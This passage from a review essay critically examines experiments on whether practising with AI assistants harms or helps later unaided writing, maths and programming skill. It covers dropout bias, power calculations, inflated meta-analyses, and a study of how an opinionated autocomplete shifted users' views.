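Participants can cause the same problem by quitting. Zhou and Fishbach (2016), in *The pitfall of experimenting on the web*, found that dropout in online experiments is common and often differs between conditions. Pacific Standard's *Thinking About Eyeliner Makes You Weigh Less* describes one of their examples, in which one group had to justify their position on gun control in writing and another group wrote nothing. In the writing group 36% quit, most of them opponents of gun control, while nobody quit the other group. Anyone who looked only at the people who finished would have concluded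 that writing increased support for gun control.

Uneven dropout is especially likely in studies of writing assistants, because writing an essay alone is more tedious than writing one with a chatbot. If reluctant writers leave the control group and stay in the chatbot group, the chatbot will seem to have made people worse at writing. Zhou and Fishbach roughly halved dropout with two simple instructions, including one at the outset about the importance of not quitting partway.

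In the larger experiment, Liu and colleagues corrected this problem by basing exclusions on the pretest, which both groups took without help. They excluded 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. The effect on solve rates was −0.20, less than half as large as before, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. Chance may explain part of the change, but the new estimate is much better. The gap remained among people who had solved all three pretest problems, with those in the AI group solving 78% of the final problems and those in the control group 85%.

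Two details of the larger experiment could still have widened the gap. Only the control group received advice to use pen and paper and take their time, so they may have had a pen in hand when they reached the final problems. One of the three final problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, also exactly repeated a practice problem. The control group had worked through it alone a few minutes earlier, while some of the AI group had only read the answer. Part of the gap may therefore reflect memory of that problem rather than skill with fractions.

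### People who had the assistant and did not use it

After the larger fraction experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the assistant. Most (61%) said they had mainly asked for answers, 27% had asked for hints or clarification, and 12% had not used it. People who asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints and 89% for those who did not use the assistant. The control group solved 77%.

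People chose how to use the assistant, so these differences may not be its effects. The group of 37 that scored 89% hardly ever opened the assistant. They did the practice problems without help, as the control group did, yet scored 12 points above the control group's 77%. The assistant is unlikely to have taught them fractions. They were probably better at fractions than average, or more determined. If so, the people who asked for answers were weaker or less determined than average, and would have scored below 77% even if AI had no effect on them.

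Liu and colleagues note that these groups did not differ significantly on the pretest, though they also say that the comparison is not necessarily causal. Judging by the reported changes in score, non-users solved about 78% of the pretest and the control group about 76%, yet they finished 12 points apart, so the pretest's three easy problems evidently could not predict who would cope with harder ones.

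A fairer estimate divides the gap between the whole groups by the difference in the share of people who used the assistant, as in an encouragement design. The AI group scored 6 points lower and 88% of it used the assistant, so the estimated effect of use is about −7 points, assuming that access had no effect on people who didn't use it. Comparing only the people who asked for answers with the whole control group would have given an estimate of −12 points.

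### A similar test with a more reticent assistant

*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar preregistered experiment with 704 adults in the United Kingdom, again using fractions rather than writing. Participants did ten practice problems and then six new ones alone. During practice, 146 people had no assistant and 137 had one based on a language model. Three other groups had the assistant plus feedback on how they used it, a points scheme that discouraged heavy use, or both.

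People who had practised with the assistant alone solved 62% of the final problems, and the control group solved 65%. The difference of −2.6 percentage points was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −10.3 to 5.1).

Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 33 points across the two groups, so the effect size is

*d* = −2.57 / 33 ≈ −0.08

Dividing the ends of the interval by 33 gives a range from −0.31 to 0.16. That range includes both zero and the −0.20 from Liu and colleagues' larger experiment, so the two results do not contradict each other.

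Maier and colleagues also had a poor chance of detecting an effect of that size. With 146 and 137 people in the two groups, the standard error of *d* is √(1/146 + 1/137), or about 0.119. Their one-sided test looked only for lower scores in the AI group, and an estimate had to be at least 1.645 standard errors below zero to be significant at the 5% level. That puts the threshold at −0.196. If the true effect is −0.20, only about half of all repetitions of the study would reach it. Maier and colleagues had planned for an effect of 0.30, for which they had the usual 80% power.

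The average of the two estimates, weighted toward the more precise one, is about −0.16, with an interval from −0.29 to −0.03. This average is a reasonable summary if both experiments measured the same effect. They may not have, because participants in the two experiments used their assistants differently and had different expectations about the test.

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, 61% of the AI group said they used the assistant mainly to get answers. The assistant in Maier and colleagues' experiment explained how to approach a problem and gave the full answer only to people who explicitly asked for it. In the assistant-only group, 39% asked for a complete answer at least once, and on average people did so for 18% of the practice problems. Maier and colleagues suggest that having to ask may have led people to do more of the work themselves.

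Maier and colleagues also told participants before they practised that they would later be tested without help. The AI group in Liu and colleagues' experiment knew only that ChatGPT would not be available for some problems. Students in the picture-copying experiments looked at the original less when they expected a memory test, and people who expect a fractions test may likewise ask the assistant for fewer answers. But neither team varied the warning or the assistant's default behaviour, so comparing the two studies cannot show whether the smaller effect was due to either of these or to chance.

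### Feedback on how people used the assistant

Maier and colleagues randomised whether participants received feedback. After each practice problem, people in the feedback groups read a short note, written by a language model, about what they had asked the assistant to do and how that affected the practice they were getting. Each note ended with a point to consider about their own understanding. No note contained an instruction to use the assistant less.

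Across the four groups with an assistant, feedback reduced the share of problems on which people asked for the full answer by 5.1 percentage points. It raised final scores by 5.3 points, with an interval from −0.1 to 10.7. Maier and colleagues' preregistered one-sided test was significant (p = 0.03), but the evidence is not strong. The points scheme gave fewer points for a correct answer when someone had asked for more help. It did not significantly change either outcome, and the points were worth no money.

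If feedback worked only by reducing requests for answers, its effects on requests and scores would imply that each percentage point of requests lowers the final test score by about one point. The assistant-only group, which asked for the answer on 18% of problems, should then have scored about 19 points below the control group. It scored 2.6 points below, and even the bottom of the interval is only 10.3 points below. Feedback may also have helped in some other way, perhaps by making people check what they understood, or the estimate of its effect on scores may be too high by chance. Or the assistant's hints may have made up for much of the practice people missed.

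People who received feedback but not the points scheme solved 67% of the final problems, about the same as people who practised without AI. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that practising with AI and feedback is better than practising without AI.

Maier and colleagues also found that participants who asked for more answers did worse on the final test, but participants chose how many to request. Those who began with less confidence in fractions asked for more answers and scored lower. The analysis adjusted for confidence, which participants rated in a single question, but it could not adjust for skill because there was no pretest.

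### Logic puzzles with a price on help

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Shang Wu and colleagues charged people for help with logic puzzles, another task that did not involve writing. Participants used five clues to put six objects in order. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes under one of three conditions, then alone again.

The control group had no help during the 20 minutes. Everyone else could press a button that revealed the correct position of one object. A solved puzzle earned one point, worth about 15 cents, and each press deducted 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in the other. The "AI" was simulated and always right, so it was closer to a hint button than a chatbot.

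#### What the random prices showed

People with cheap help asked for it 6.7 times on average, against 3.3 times for people with expensive help. Between the first and last stages, the number of objects placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 in the control group, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help. One would expect this order if help replaces practice.

The evidence for both the difference in requests and the smaller improvement with cheap help is weak. Shang Wu and colleagues report one-sided p-values below 0.10, and neither result would pass the usual two-sided test at the 5% level. Accuracy in the last stage was almost identical in the three groups. The clearest difference was in speed. People who had received cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the control group and 87 for those who had received expensive help. The slower group may have been less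 fluent or may have become more cautious. Occasional hints did not visibly harm performance, since the group with expensive help was no slower than the control group.

Exclusions may have affected this experiment too. Shang Wu and colleagues recruited 150 people and analysed 124. They excluded eight of the other 26 because their accounts of their AI use did not match the logs. That rule would presumably exclude few people from a group that had no AI button.

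#### What the comparison of users showed

People who had asked for help placed 3.42 objects per minute in the last stage, and people who had not asked placed 3.86. The 75 who had not asked include all 42 members of the control group, who could not ask, and 33 people who had the button and never pressed it, so this is not a clean comparison of AI with no AI. As in the larger fraction experiment, the people who declined help may already have been better at the task.

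Shang Wu and colleagues also fitted a statistical model of how much each person's ability had changed. People who spent a larger share of their time working on a puzzle before asking for help improved more, while the number of requests made no detectable difference. If asking later causes the improvement, that would favour assistants that wait until the user has made an attempt. But Shang Wu and colleagues describe the result only as an association, and people who are learning quickly also need help later, or not at all. Researchers could test whether the delay itself helps by making the button unavailable for the first minute of each puzzle for a random half of participants.

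### Why scores might fall straight away

If practising with an assistant lowers scores by about 0.2 standard deviations immediately after it is removed, there are at least three possible reasons. People may have missed practice, they may be less willing to try, or the sudden change may have disrupted their work. The cause is important for writers because missed practice could add up over a year of essays, while a few bad minutes after losing a chatbot may not matter at all.

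#### Missed practice

The control group in a fraction experiment works through every practice problem, while people who ask for answers work through fewer, so they could score lower than the control group afterward without having lost any skill. Liu and colleagues point out that people who asked for answers scored 11 percentage points lower on the final problems than on the pretest. This drop does not establish a loss of skill, because the pretest had only one-step problems and two of the three final problems had more steps.

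Researchers could settle this by adding a third group that spends the practice period on something unrelated, such as watching a film. If people who had the assistant do as well as this group on the final problems, they only missed out on practice. If they do worse, the assistant also affected them in some other way.

#### Less willingness to try

Skipped problems account for roughly half of the gap between the AI and control groups in Liu and colleagues' experiments. In the larger fraction experiment, the AI group skipped 10% of the final problems and got 19% wrong, while the control group skipped 7% and got 16% wrong, so skipping accounts for 3 of the 6 points between them. It accounts for 9 of 17 points in the smaller fraction experiment and about 7 of 13 in the reading experiment.

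About half of each gap comes from people who gave no real answer. Separating these people from those who answered wrongly doesn't separate motivation from skill. Someone who doesn't know how to divide fractions has good reason to skip the problem when a right answer earns nothing, and someone who is bored may type a careless answer instead of skipping.

*Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation*, by Wu, Liu and colleagues, reports the four experiments that Fourie cites on motivation and boredom. Unlike the puzzle and fraction experiments, which other researchers ran, these involved writing. The tasks included writing Facebook posts and drafting emails, according to Advisory Board's *The pros and cons of using generative AI at work* (2025). Working with AI improved the immediate result, but the improvement did not carry over to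 the next task, which people did alone. Despite being bored, people also felt more in control once they worked alone. The disappearance of the benefit does not show that people lost skill, and people who say they are bored may still do the work properly. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, people who had practised with the assistant rated their mental effort on the final test at 7.8 out of 9, compared with 7.6 in the control group, so there was no sign that they had stopped trying.

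Paying a random half of each group for every correct final answer would directly test whether the gap comes from low effort or missed practice. If payment closes the gap, people could do the problems but hadn't bothered, whereas if the gap stays, missed practice becomes more likely. Payment would also make supervision more important. Adding an unrelated task at the end would help too, since boredom should affect performance on it but missed fraction practice should not.

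#### Disruption from the change

Losing the assistant may disrupt people's work, as Kelly and Risko suspected happened when participants in their study lost their word lists. Someone used to reading a chatbot's replies may need to find a pen, slow down and remember how she used to do the task. Liu and colleagues tried to account for this disruption by taking a sidebar away from the control group too. But the sidebar contained three solutions that participants had already seen, and losing those is much less disruptive than losing a tool that answers any question.

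If disruption is the cause, the gap should be widest on the first problem after the assistant is removed and then shrink. Three final problems are too few to show this reliably. Researchers could set a longer final test and give a random half of each group a five-minute break before it. A break would be better than extra warm-up problems, which would also supply some of the missing practice. A test a day later would help separate missed practice from the other two explanations, since surprise and boredom should mostly have worn off by then.

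Each of these additions needs a large study. Testing whether payment removes an effect of 0.2 altogether would take about 3,200 people, as many as the essay experiment with warned and unwarned students. Liu and colleagues recruited 1,222 people across their three experiments.

#### An email task with no drop

The experiment with the most realistic writing task found no immediate loss of performance. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces and colleagues asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to answer an email from their boss at an imaginary business. They had to work out from several documents what was wrong with the business, explain the problem and propose a solution. Only some had an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Immediately afterwards, everyone explained the root cause again, without the assistant, and answered questions about what they had read.

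People who had used the assistant did no worse on these questions than the control group. Among less educated participants, those who had used it did slightly better, by 0.17 standard deviations. Participants could earn up to about $18 in gift cards depending on how well they did, including on the follow-up questions, so they had more reason to try than people in the fraction experiments. This fits the view that an immediate drop is partly due to people being less willing to try, but the two tasks differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be strong evidence.

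The follow-up questions were also about the same business problem. Someone who had read a good diagnosis from the assistant could repeat it a few minutes later without being any better at diagnosing problems or writing. To measure a change in either skill, Cruces and colleagues would have needed to have everyone answer a second email, about a different business, without the assistant.

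## Learning and retention after practice with AI

Cruces and colleagues asked their follow-up questions immediately after the email task, so they could not tell what people would retain a week later. Psychologists distinguish performance during practice from learning, the lasting change that practice produces, because people can perform well in practice and learn little.

A student's practice scores can rise because of temporary help, such as a chatbot or a lecture she heard that morning. Harder practice can lower them. Recalling an argument from memory produces more mistakes than rereading it, but people tend to remember it better afterwards. Psychologists call such obstacles "desirable difficulties". An assistant that removes them may raise a student's marks during practice but reduce what she learns from it.

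If a writer has practiced with a chatbot by writing about congestion charging, a delayed test on a new task measures her skill better than an immediate test on the same one. By then temporary influences have worn off, and she cannot simply repeat the chatbot's argument.

### Reflective writing with and without support

*Moving Beyond Review* (Neshaei, Davis and Käser, 2026) shows that practice scores can be misleading. In its experiment, 93 trainee medical assistants in Switzerland wrote three short reflections on events at work. They wrote the first alone, the second a week later with supporting software, and the third alone again up to seven days after that.

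In the supported session of about 50 minutes, all the trainees answered questions about the event before writing. A chatbot asked 45 randomly chosen trainees these questions and picked out key points from their answers. The other 48 answered the same questions in fixed text boxes. Both groups then received AI feedback on the structure of their drafts. The researchers gave each reflection one point for each of six recommended parts it contained, such as an analysis or a plan of action.

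| Group | Alone, before | With support | Alone, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot questions | 2.13 | 4.38 | 2.40 |
| Fixed questions | 2.10 | 4.71 | 2.42 |

The trainees' scores for structuring a reflection roughly doubled from the first reflection to the second. In both groups, only about 12% of that gain remained in the third reflection, and the difference from the first was not statistically significant. A teacher who saw only the first two scores would therefore overestimate how much the trainees had improved.

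The groups did not differ significantly from each other either, so the result cannot be attributed to the chatbot. Only three trainees asked the chatbot a question of their own, and the rest used it much like a worksheet. With about 46 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.6 standard deviations or more. No group practised without support, so the experiment cannot show whether supported practice taught more or less than ordinary practice. The paper mentions no preregistration.

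### Cover letters practised with AI

Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Coach not crutch*, found a lasting benefit in much larger experiments. They ran three, all preregistered, with more than 7,000 adults recruited online. The first had 2,238 participants and five stages:

1. Everyone spent two minutes improving a badly written cover letter.
2. Everyone took a short lesson on five principles of professional writing: use fewer words, make reading easy, make the text easy to navigate, use enough formatting but no more, and make it easy to respond.
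3. A random third practised by rewriting another letter with an AI tool that instantly revised text according to the five principles. Another third rewrote the letter alone, and the rest skipped practice.
4. Everyone had seven minutes to rewrite a new letter without AI, with copying and pasting disabled and a reward for good work.
5. The researchers invited participants to take a similar test one day later.

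On the first test, people who had practised with AI wrote better letters than people who had practised alone (*d* = 0.38) and people who had not practised (*d* = 0.47). A day later the differences were 0.41 and 0.46. The AI group had also put in less effort, practising for 3.7 minutes on average, against 4.2 for those who worked alone, and pressing about a quarter as many keys. Still, 95% of the AI group edited the tool's version at least once.

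The group that benefited reported learning only about as much as the other groups did. When Lira and colleagues described the experiment to 150 other people, 65% predicted that practising alone would teach more than practising with AI.

The next-day result is probably based on fewer people than the researchers suggest in the main text. They say they contacted everyone again and 87% responded, which would be about 1,940 people, but their graph of the results shows 1,294, or 58% of the original sample. They may not have invited everyone, since an appendix gives the response rate as a share of those "recontacted". Response rates were similar in the three groups, so a serious bias is unlikely.

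#### What practising alone taught

A day later, people who had practised alone wrote no better than people who had skipped practice (*d* = 0.05, not significant), even though those who practised had received one AI-written suggestion for improving their practice letter. They evidently learned almost nothing from the four minutes they spent rewriting it straight after a lesson.

This limits what the experiment can show about lost practice, because replacing practice that has no effect cannot do much harm. The student could lose more by using an assistant for her ten essays if writing them alone would have taught her something, as it did for the hypothetical classmates who gained six marks. To find out whether AI can safely replace practice, researchers need a control group that improves through practice.

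#### How the researchers scored the letters

OpenAI's GPT-4o rated every letter from 0 to 10 on each of the five principles, and the average was the main outcome. Its ratings agreed with those of two trained people about as well as the two agreed with each other (correlations of 0.70 and 0.74). Ratings by another company's model, Claude, showed similar effects, so GPT-4o was probably not just favouring text that resembled its own.

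The scoring is still closely matched to the tool, because the test measured how well people followed the same five principles the AI used to revise letters. As a broader measure, separate readers who did not know who had practised with AI compared pairs of letters and chose which applicant they would rather interview. They chose letters by the AI group 54% of the time, compared with 50% for people who had practised alone and 47% for those with no practice.

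Readers also favoured the AI group's letters, but the difference looks smaller. If they had chosen purely by the quality GPT-4o measured, effects of 0.38 and 0.47 imply that the AI group's letters would have won about 62% of their comparisons. They won 54%, which corresponds to an effect of only 0.14. The true improvement may be larger, because inconsistency in individual readers' choices pulls the percentage towards 50. But employers would probably notice less of a difference than the main result suggests.

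#### Learning from one good example

In another experiment, with 2,003 people, Lira and colleagues replaced the no-practice group with one that only looked at a letter the AI had rewritten and did no writing during practice. This group later did as well as people who had practised with the tool, and better than people who had practised alone (*d* = 0.37). In a smaller follow-up the next day, they still did better than people who had practised alone (*d* = 0.32).

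So the benefit seems to come from seeing a good example, as Lira and colleagues conclude, but it is unclear what people learned from it. They may have understood how to apply the principles or picked up a format. In the paper's illustration, the tool turns a long paragraph about the applicant's experience into three short, labelled points. Someone could copy that layout into their next letter without getting better at choosing what to include.

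The scoring would reward this, because one of the five ratings concerned formatting and another partly concerned headings and visible structure. AI raters can also give too much credit for layout. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026), which reports a different writing experiment, found that visible headings affected its AI rater's scores beyond what human ratings could explain. The researchers removed all the formatting and rescored the texts. Doing the same with the cover letters would show how much of the benefit comes from layout.

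A comparison with professional editors also suggests that people learned something fairly specific. In an experiment, 2,997 people drafted a letter and revised it the next day with the AI tool, with comments and a rewritten version from an experienced editor, or with Google Search. On the later unaided test, the AI group scored higher than the editor group on the five principles (*d* = 0.20), but readers were equally likely to want to interview people from either group. The editors' rewritten letters followed the principles less closely than the AI's, but may have taught other things that readers valued and the ratings didn't measure.

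Testing people on a different kind of document would help show whether they had learned a general skill or only one format. In *Enhancing Procedural Writing Through Personalized Example Retrieval*, Mejia-Domenzain, Frej and colleagues (2025) had people practise writing recipes, then tested them on instructions for assembling furniture. Participants could apply the general structure of instructions to the new task, but the five ways of practising seemed about equally good for this. The versions with personalised feedback had an extra benefit only for recipes. If cover letters work the same way, much of the advantage of AI could disappear when people have to write a report or a complaint.

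### An essay and a test one week later

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) tested a task closer to university work. They registered the trial and recruited 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. Students had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. A random half could use AI, and the others could use only ordinary resources such as websites and the library. Staff supervised both groups, which made hidden AI use unlikely.

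Everyone then took a short test without help. About a week later, they took another and wrote a second essay on the same topic, again without help.

| Outcome | Advantage of the AI group, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| First essay, AI allowed for one group | 0.34 |
| Unaided test, same session | 0.28 |
| Unaided test, one week later | 0.21 |
| Unaided essay, one week later | 0.24 |

About 70% of the students who were allowed to use AI did so. If permission made no difference to the rest, the effect after a week on the knowledge of those who used it was about 0.21/0.7, or 0.30. The estimates are imprecise, because a trial with about 105 people per group can reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 or larger unless the analysis removes some of the variation between students.

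The benefit extended beyond multiple-choice questions to the second essay. But that essay answered a new question about the same topic, so students could have written better essays because they knew more about carbon capture. The trial therefore provides good evidence about retention of knowledge but much weaker evidence about learning to write.

The students most often asked AI to explain concepts. Compared with the control group, they spent a slightly smaller share of their time writing and more of it reading and searching. Total time was about the same in both groups, which may matter because AI could teach more per minute and still reduce learning if people use it to finish early. Contractor and Reyes mainly tested how much students learn per minute. Cash and colleagues describe an experiment by Melumad and Yun in which people learned about a topic from AI or from a Google search and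 then wrote advice to a friend unaided. The AI group spent less time learning, and their advice was shorter and less helpful.

They also compared students according to how they had used AI. Those who used it to explain or discuss the material still did better than the control group after a week, while those who had it write for them lost their initial advantage. This is plausible, but students chose how to use AI, and only 9% of users, about seven people, mainly had it do the work.

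### Other experiments with writers at work

Contractor and Reyes also describe a 2026 experiment by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unassisted work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Perhaps only experienced lawyers can see why a suggested draft is better than their own. The tool studied by Lira and colleagues helped weak and strong writers about equally, perhaps because even a weak writer can see that a cover letter has become shorter.

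In an experiment by Kewenig and colleagues, 297 participants wrote two workplace briefs with an AI chatbot. During the first brief, a random half also had a panel that asked them to specify their goals and divide up the task. The group with the panel wrote better first briefs (by 0.29 standard deviations) and better second briefs (by 0.21), even though the panel was gone by then. Everyone still had the chatbot for the second brief, so the study did not measure unaided writing. The panel group may have learned to give the chatbot better instructions, which is a useful skill but a different one. The researchers did not preregister the study.

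Many writing experiments, including the two below, have no unaided test and so cannot show what anyone learned. Christenson, de Langis and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior*, gave 24 students no, limited or unlimited access to a chatbot for one essay. Susanto, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *The Crutch or the Ceiling?*, studied texts that 90 secondary school students in Hong Kong wrote with older and newer models, and warn that newer models may hide how well weaker students can write.

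In the experiments that tested unaided writing after a delay, participants used an assistant for at most one session of about 50 minutes, and the longest delay was about a week. Kosmyna and colleagues' brain-recording study of essay writing had repeated sessions, but only 18 of its 54 participants took part in the last one. Writing the ten essays in the student's course would take many times longer than 50 minutes, and nobody has run a randomised experiment of comparable length and tested the students' writing months afterwards.

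### Mathematics and programming

The best-known evidence that AI can raise practice scores while reducing learning comes from school mathematics. Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied high school classes in Turkey, where students practised new material with one of two AI assistants or with no AI. One assistant would solve the practice problems for them, while the other tutored them with hints designed by teachers and did not give the answers.

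Cash and colleagues report that students with the unrestricted assistant did better than the control group on the practice problems but worse on a later test without AI. Students who had used the tutor did no worse on that test than the control group. This comparison is especially useful because students did not choose which assistant they used. It shows that an assistant's design can affect results even when the material is the same, but not which part of the design mattered, because the tutor both withheld answers and gave better guidance.

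Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 software developers who had to learn an unfamiliar Python library (a collection of ready-made code). *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reports that the developers with AI scored lower on a later quiz about the library, especially if they had delegated the writing of code. The study assigned AI access at random, but developers chose whether to delegate, so delegating may not have caused the especially low scores.

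Oertel and colleagues tested whether people understand code that AI has written for them. Each of their 35 participants completed one programming task alone and another with a chatbot, then looked for errors that the researchers had secretly added to both programs. Participants found 11% more of the errors in the code they had written themselves and finished 20% faster. The experiment measured how well they understood a particular program, not whether they had become worse programmers.

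The table compares these experiments with the ones on writing. Positive effects mean that people who had practised with AI did better without it.

| Experiment | People | Practice with AI | Delay | Unaided result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lira and colleagues, cover letters | 2,238 adults | One letter, about 4 minutes | None, then 1 day | 0.38, then 0.41, against practice alone |
| Contractor and Reyes, essay on a new topic | 211 undergraduates | Up to 35 minutes | None, then about 1 week | 0.28, then 0.21, on knowledge; 0.24 on the later essay |
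| Neshaei and colleagues, reflections | 93 trainees | One session, about 50 minutes | Up to 7 days | No significant difference from fixed questions |
| Bastani and colleagues, mathematics | High school students | Practice problems in class | Later test | Unrestricted assistant worse than no AI; tutor no worse |
| Shen and Tamkin, programming | 52 developers | One unfamiliar library | Later quiz | Lower scores with AI |
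| Oertel and colleagues, programming | 35 students, staff and developers | One short task | Same session | More errors found in self-written code |

### Homework marks and supervised exams

Schools and universities have much more data than any of these experiments, and some researchers have begun to compare coursework with exams. Kewenig and colleagues summarise three recent field studies: one by Bastani and colleagues, one by Strömberg, Lei and Wu in Chinese secondary schools, and one by Rismanchian and colleagues on mathematics problems. AI generally improved students' results where they could use it, as in homework or unsupervised tests, and lowered them where they could not, as in closed-book exams.

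To show that AI reduced learning, researchers need exam marks from a comparison group, because the gap between homework and exam marks can grow without any loss of learning. Suppose a class averages 70 on homework and 65 on exams before chatbots arrive, and 82 on homework and 65 on exams afterwards. The gap has grown from 5 marks to 17, but the students know as much as before.

Kewenig and colleagues describe a study by Dumlao and colleagues at a large American university, which compared courses where students could easily use AI with courses where they could not. It found that the arrival of ChatGPT had no significant effect on grades. But course grades often combine homework and exam marks, so a rise in one could hide a fall in the other. Such studies are much more informative when they report supervised exam results separately.

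The ideal measure for writing would be an exam essay marked by someone who does not know whether the student used AI during the year. The field studies of mathematics give reason to expect that homework essays would not reveal a loss in writing skill if there were one, but they are not evidence of how large that loss would be.

### Meta-analyses of AI and learning

Meta-analyses seem to compensate for the small number of long experiments, and several have reported very large benefits. Deng and colleagues (2025) found an average effect of 0.70 standard deviations across 62 studies of ChatGPT, and Wang and Fan (2025) found 0.87 across 51. Yeo and Lansford (2025), in *Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Educational Functioning*, reviewed 228 studies of various kinds of AI and found a correlation of 0.53 with cognitive outcomes, which corresponds to a *d* of about 1.25 for two groups of equal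 size.

#### Tests with the tool and tests without it

In *Color Me Confounded*, Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026) examined the studies behind the two ChatGPT meta-analyses, one by Deng and colleagues and the other by Wang and Fan. They point out that both meta-analyses used outcomes such as "academic performance" and "learning performance", which can include work that students did with ChatGPT. Yet Deng and colleagues asked in their title whether ChatGPT enhances learning, and Wang and Fan recommended it for supporting learning across school grades.

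These two averages are therefore evidence about assisted performance, or at best about a mixture of assisted and unaided performance. Lawson and colleagues looked separately at the studies that measured learning directly. Most often, the ChatGPT group did better, but in many of these comparisons the groups also differed in how they were taught, how long they studied or how much they practised for the test. Other papers did not give enough detail to tell whether the groups differed in these ways.

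In a narrower review of 15 studies of generative AI in mathematics, Strohmaier, Bödefeld and Reinhold (2026) found a smaller average effect (0.31). They plan to update their analysis regularly. But an average across different kinds of assistant has limited value when one kind does harm and another does not, as Bastani and colleagues found.

#### Unpublished results and a retraction

Publication bias arises when researchers and journals are more likely to publish favourable results. Suppose that AI has no effect on learning, many teams test it with 25 students per group, and only significant benefits get published. The standard error is √(2/25), or 0.28 standard deviations, so an estimate has to reach about 0.55 to be significant. The estimates that exceed that by chance average about 0.66. A meta-analysis of the published studies would therefore report a large benefit even though the true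 effect is zero.

Real publication bias is rarely so complete, but it appears to be severe in this field. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, Bartoš, Bujak and colleagues (2026) collected 1,840 effects from 67 meta-analyses. After they adjusted for publication bias, the average effect fell by about two thirds, to 0.20, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.32. *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT* (2026) reanalyzed Wang and Fan's data and reached the conclusion in its title. According to Lawson and colleagues, the journal retracted Wang and Fan's paper on 22 April 2026 because discrepancies had reduced the editor's confidence in its analysis and conclusions.

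Effects also vary widely around the average of 0.20. Bartoš and colleagues estimate that the effect in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere from −1.52 to 1.91. If effects are roughly normally distributed over that range, about two in five would be negative. They also could not find a type of study in which AI reliably helped. A teacher deciding whether to allow a chatbot for essays can conclude very little from the average. Adjusting for publication bias also does not correct for studies that let students use AI during the test.

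### Replacing a step or showing how to do it

The experiments conflict less than they appear to, because the assistants did different things. In Bastani and colleagues' classes, the unrestricted assistant could work out the solution, which was the step students needed to practise. The tutor left that step to them. Lira and colleagues' tool also did the work, but its output showed people how to do it, and the practice it replaced was nearly useless. Most of Contractor and Reyes's students used AI to explain the topic and still wrote at least part of the essay themselves.

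Lira and colleagues suggest that examples might help more in some subjects than in others because a finished letter shows most of what makes it good, whereas the final answer to a mathematics problem often doesn't show the method. Examples may teach writing less well than this comparison implies, though, because an essay doesn't show all of the method behind its argument either. A reader can see which objection the writer chose to answer, but not the ones she considered and rejected.

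Shen and Tamkin's result is also evidence against the idea that seeing a solution is enough to learn from it. Developers can read code just as people can read a letter, but those who had AI write it still learned less about the library. They may have had little reason to read the code closely because they had a program to finish, whereas Lira and colleagues' example-only group only had to read. An example may teach people only if they study it, and students may not do that when they have a deadline.

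The order of work could matter for the same reason. Kewenig and colleagues describe an experiment by Wong and Qiu (2026) in which some students had to come up with ideas before consulting a chatbot. These students did no better at first, but they improved the most on a later creative task done without the chatbot. Someone who has already tried a problem may pay more attention to how the chatbot's answer differs from their own.

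This explanation fits most of the results, but it is easy to explain results that are already known. A fairer test would randomly assign students to write an argument themselves or not, and to see a good AI-written argument or not, in all four combinations. A month later, all the students would write about a new topic without help. With 200 students in each combination, researchers could test each part of the explanation by comparing 400 students with 400 others, enough to detect an effect of 0.2. If the explanation is right, both writing and seeing an example should help, and students who only saw the AI-written argument should do worse than those who also wrote their own.

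## Opinions after writing with a biased assistant

A student whose chatbot keeps supplying arguments for congestion charging may come to support it, whether or not her writing improves. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) ran the first large experiment on this in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 American adults to write at least five sentences about whether social media is good for society, on a page that looked like a Reddit discussion.

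Jakesch and colleagues randomly assigned 507 people to write alone. The others had an autocomplete assistant based on GPT-3, which suggested a continuation about a second and a half after they stopped typing. They could accept it word by word, ask for another or keep typing. Hidden instructions made the suggestions favourable to social media for 508 people and critical of it for 491. In early trials, a single instruction was not enough because the model's text drifted towards whatever the writer was arguing, so the researchers inserted a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. In the experiment, 86% of the complete sentences the assistant suggested supported the intended side.

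Another 500 people judged whether each sentence in the posts presented social media as good, bad, both or neither. The favourable assistant roughly doubled the odds that a sentence praised social media, and the critical one roughly doubled the odds of criticism. Each assistant moved the average opinion in the posts by about 0.5 standard deviations. The effect was largest among people who wrote fastest, so some may have accepted suggestions just to finish sooner. But the effect was still 0.34 standard deviations among people who spent four to six minutes on their posts.

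Later in the session, participants said whether social media was good for society. In the control group, 35% said yes, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. The effect sizes were 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one, so people's stated opinions shifted less than half as much as their text did. With about 500 people per group, the experiment was large enough to detect effects of this size. The two assisted groups differed by about 0.4. Both had an assistant that interrupted them and finished their sentences, so the difference must come from which side the assistant favoured.

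Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for opinions before the task, because people who have just stated an opinion may stick to it. Instead, they asked participants at the end to recall what they had thought beforehand, and found that the assistant had shifted these recollections too, by 0.14 standard deviations. Because participants were randomly assigned to groups, this shift does not undermine the main result. But it means that asking people whether an assistant has changed their minds could miss most of the change.

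### Measuring opinions weeks before the essay

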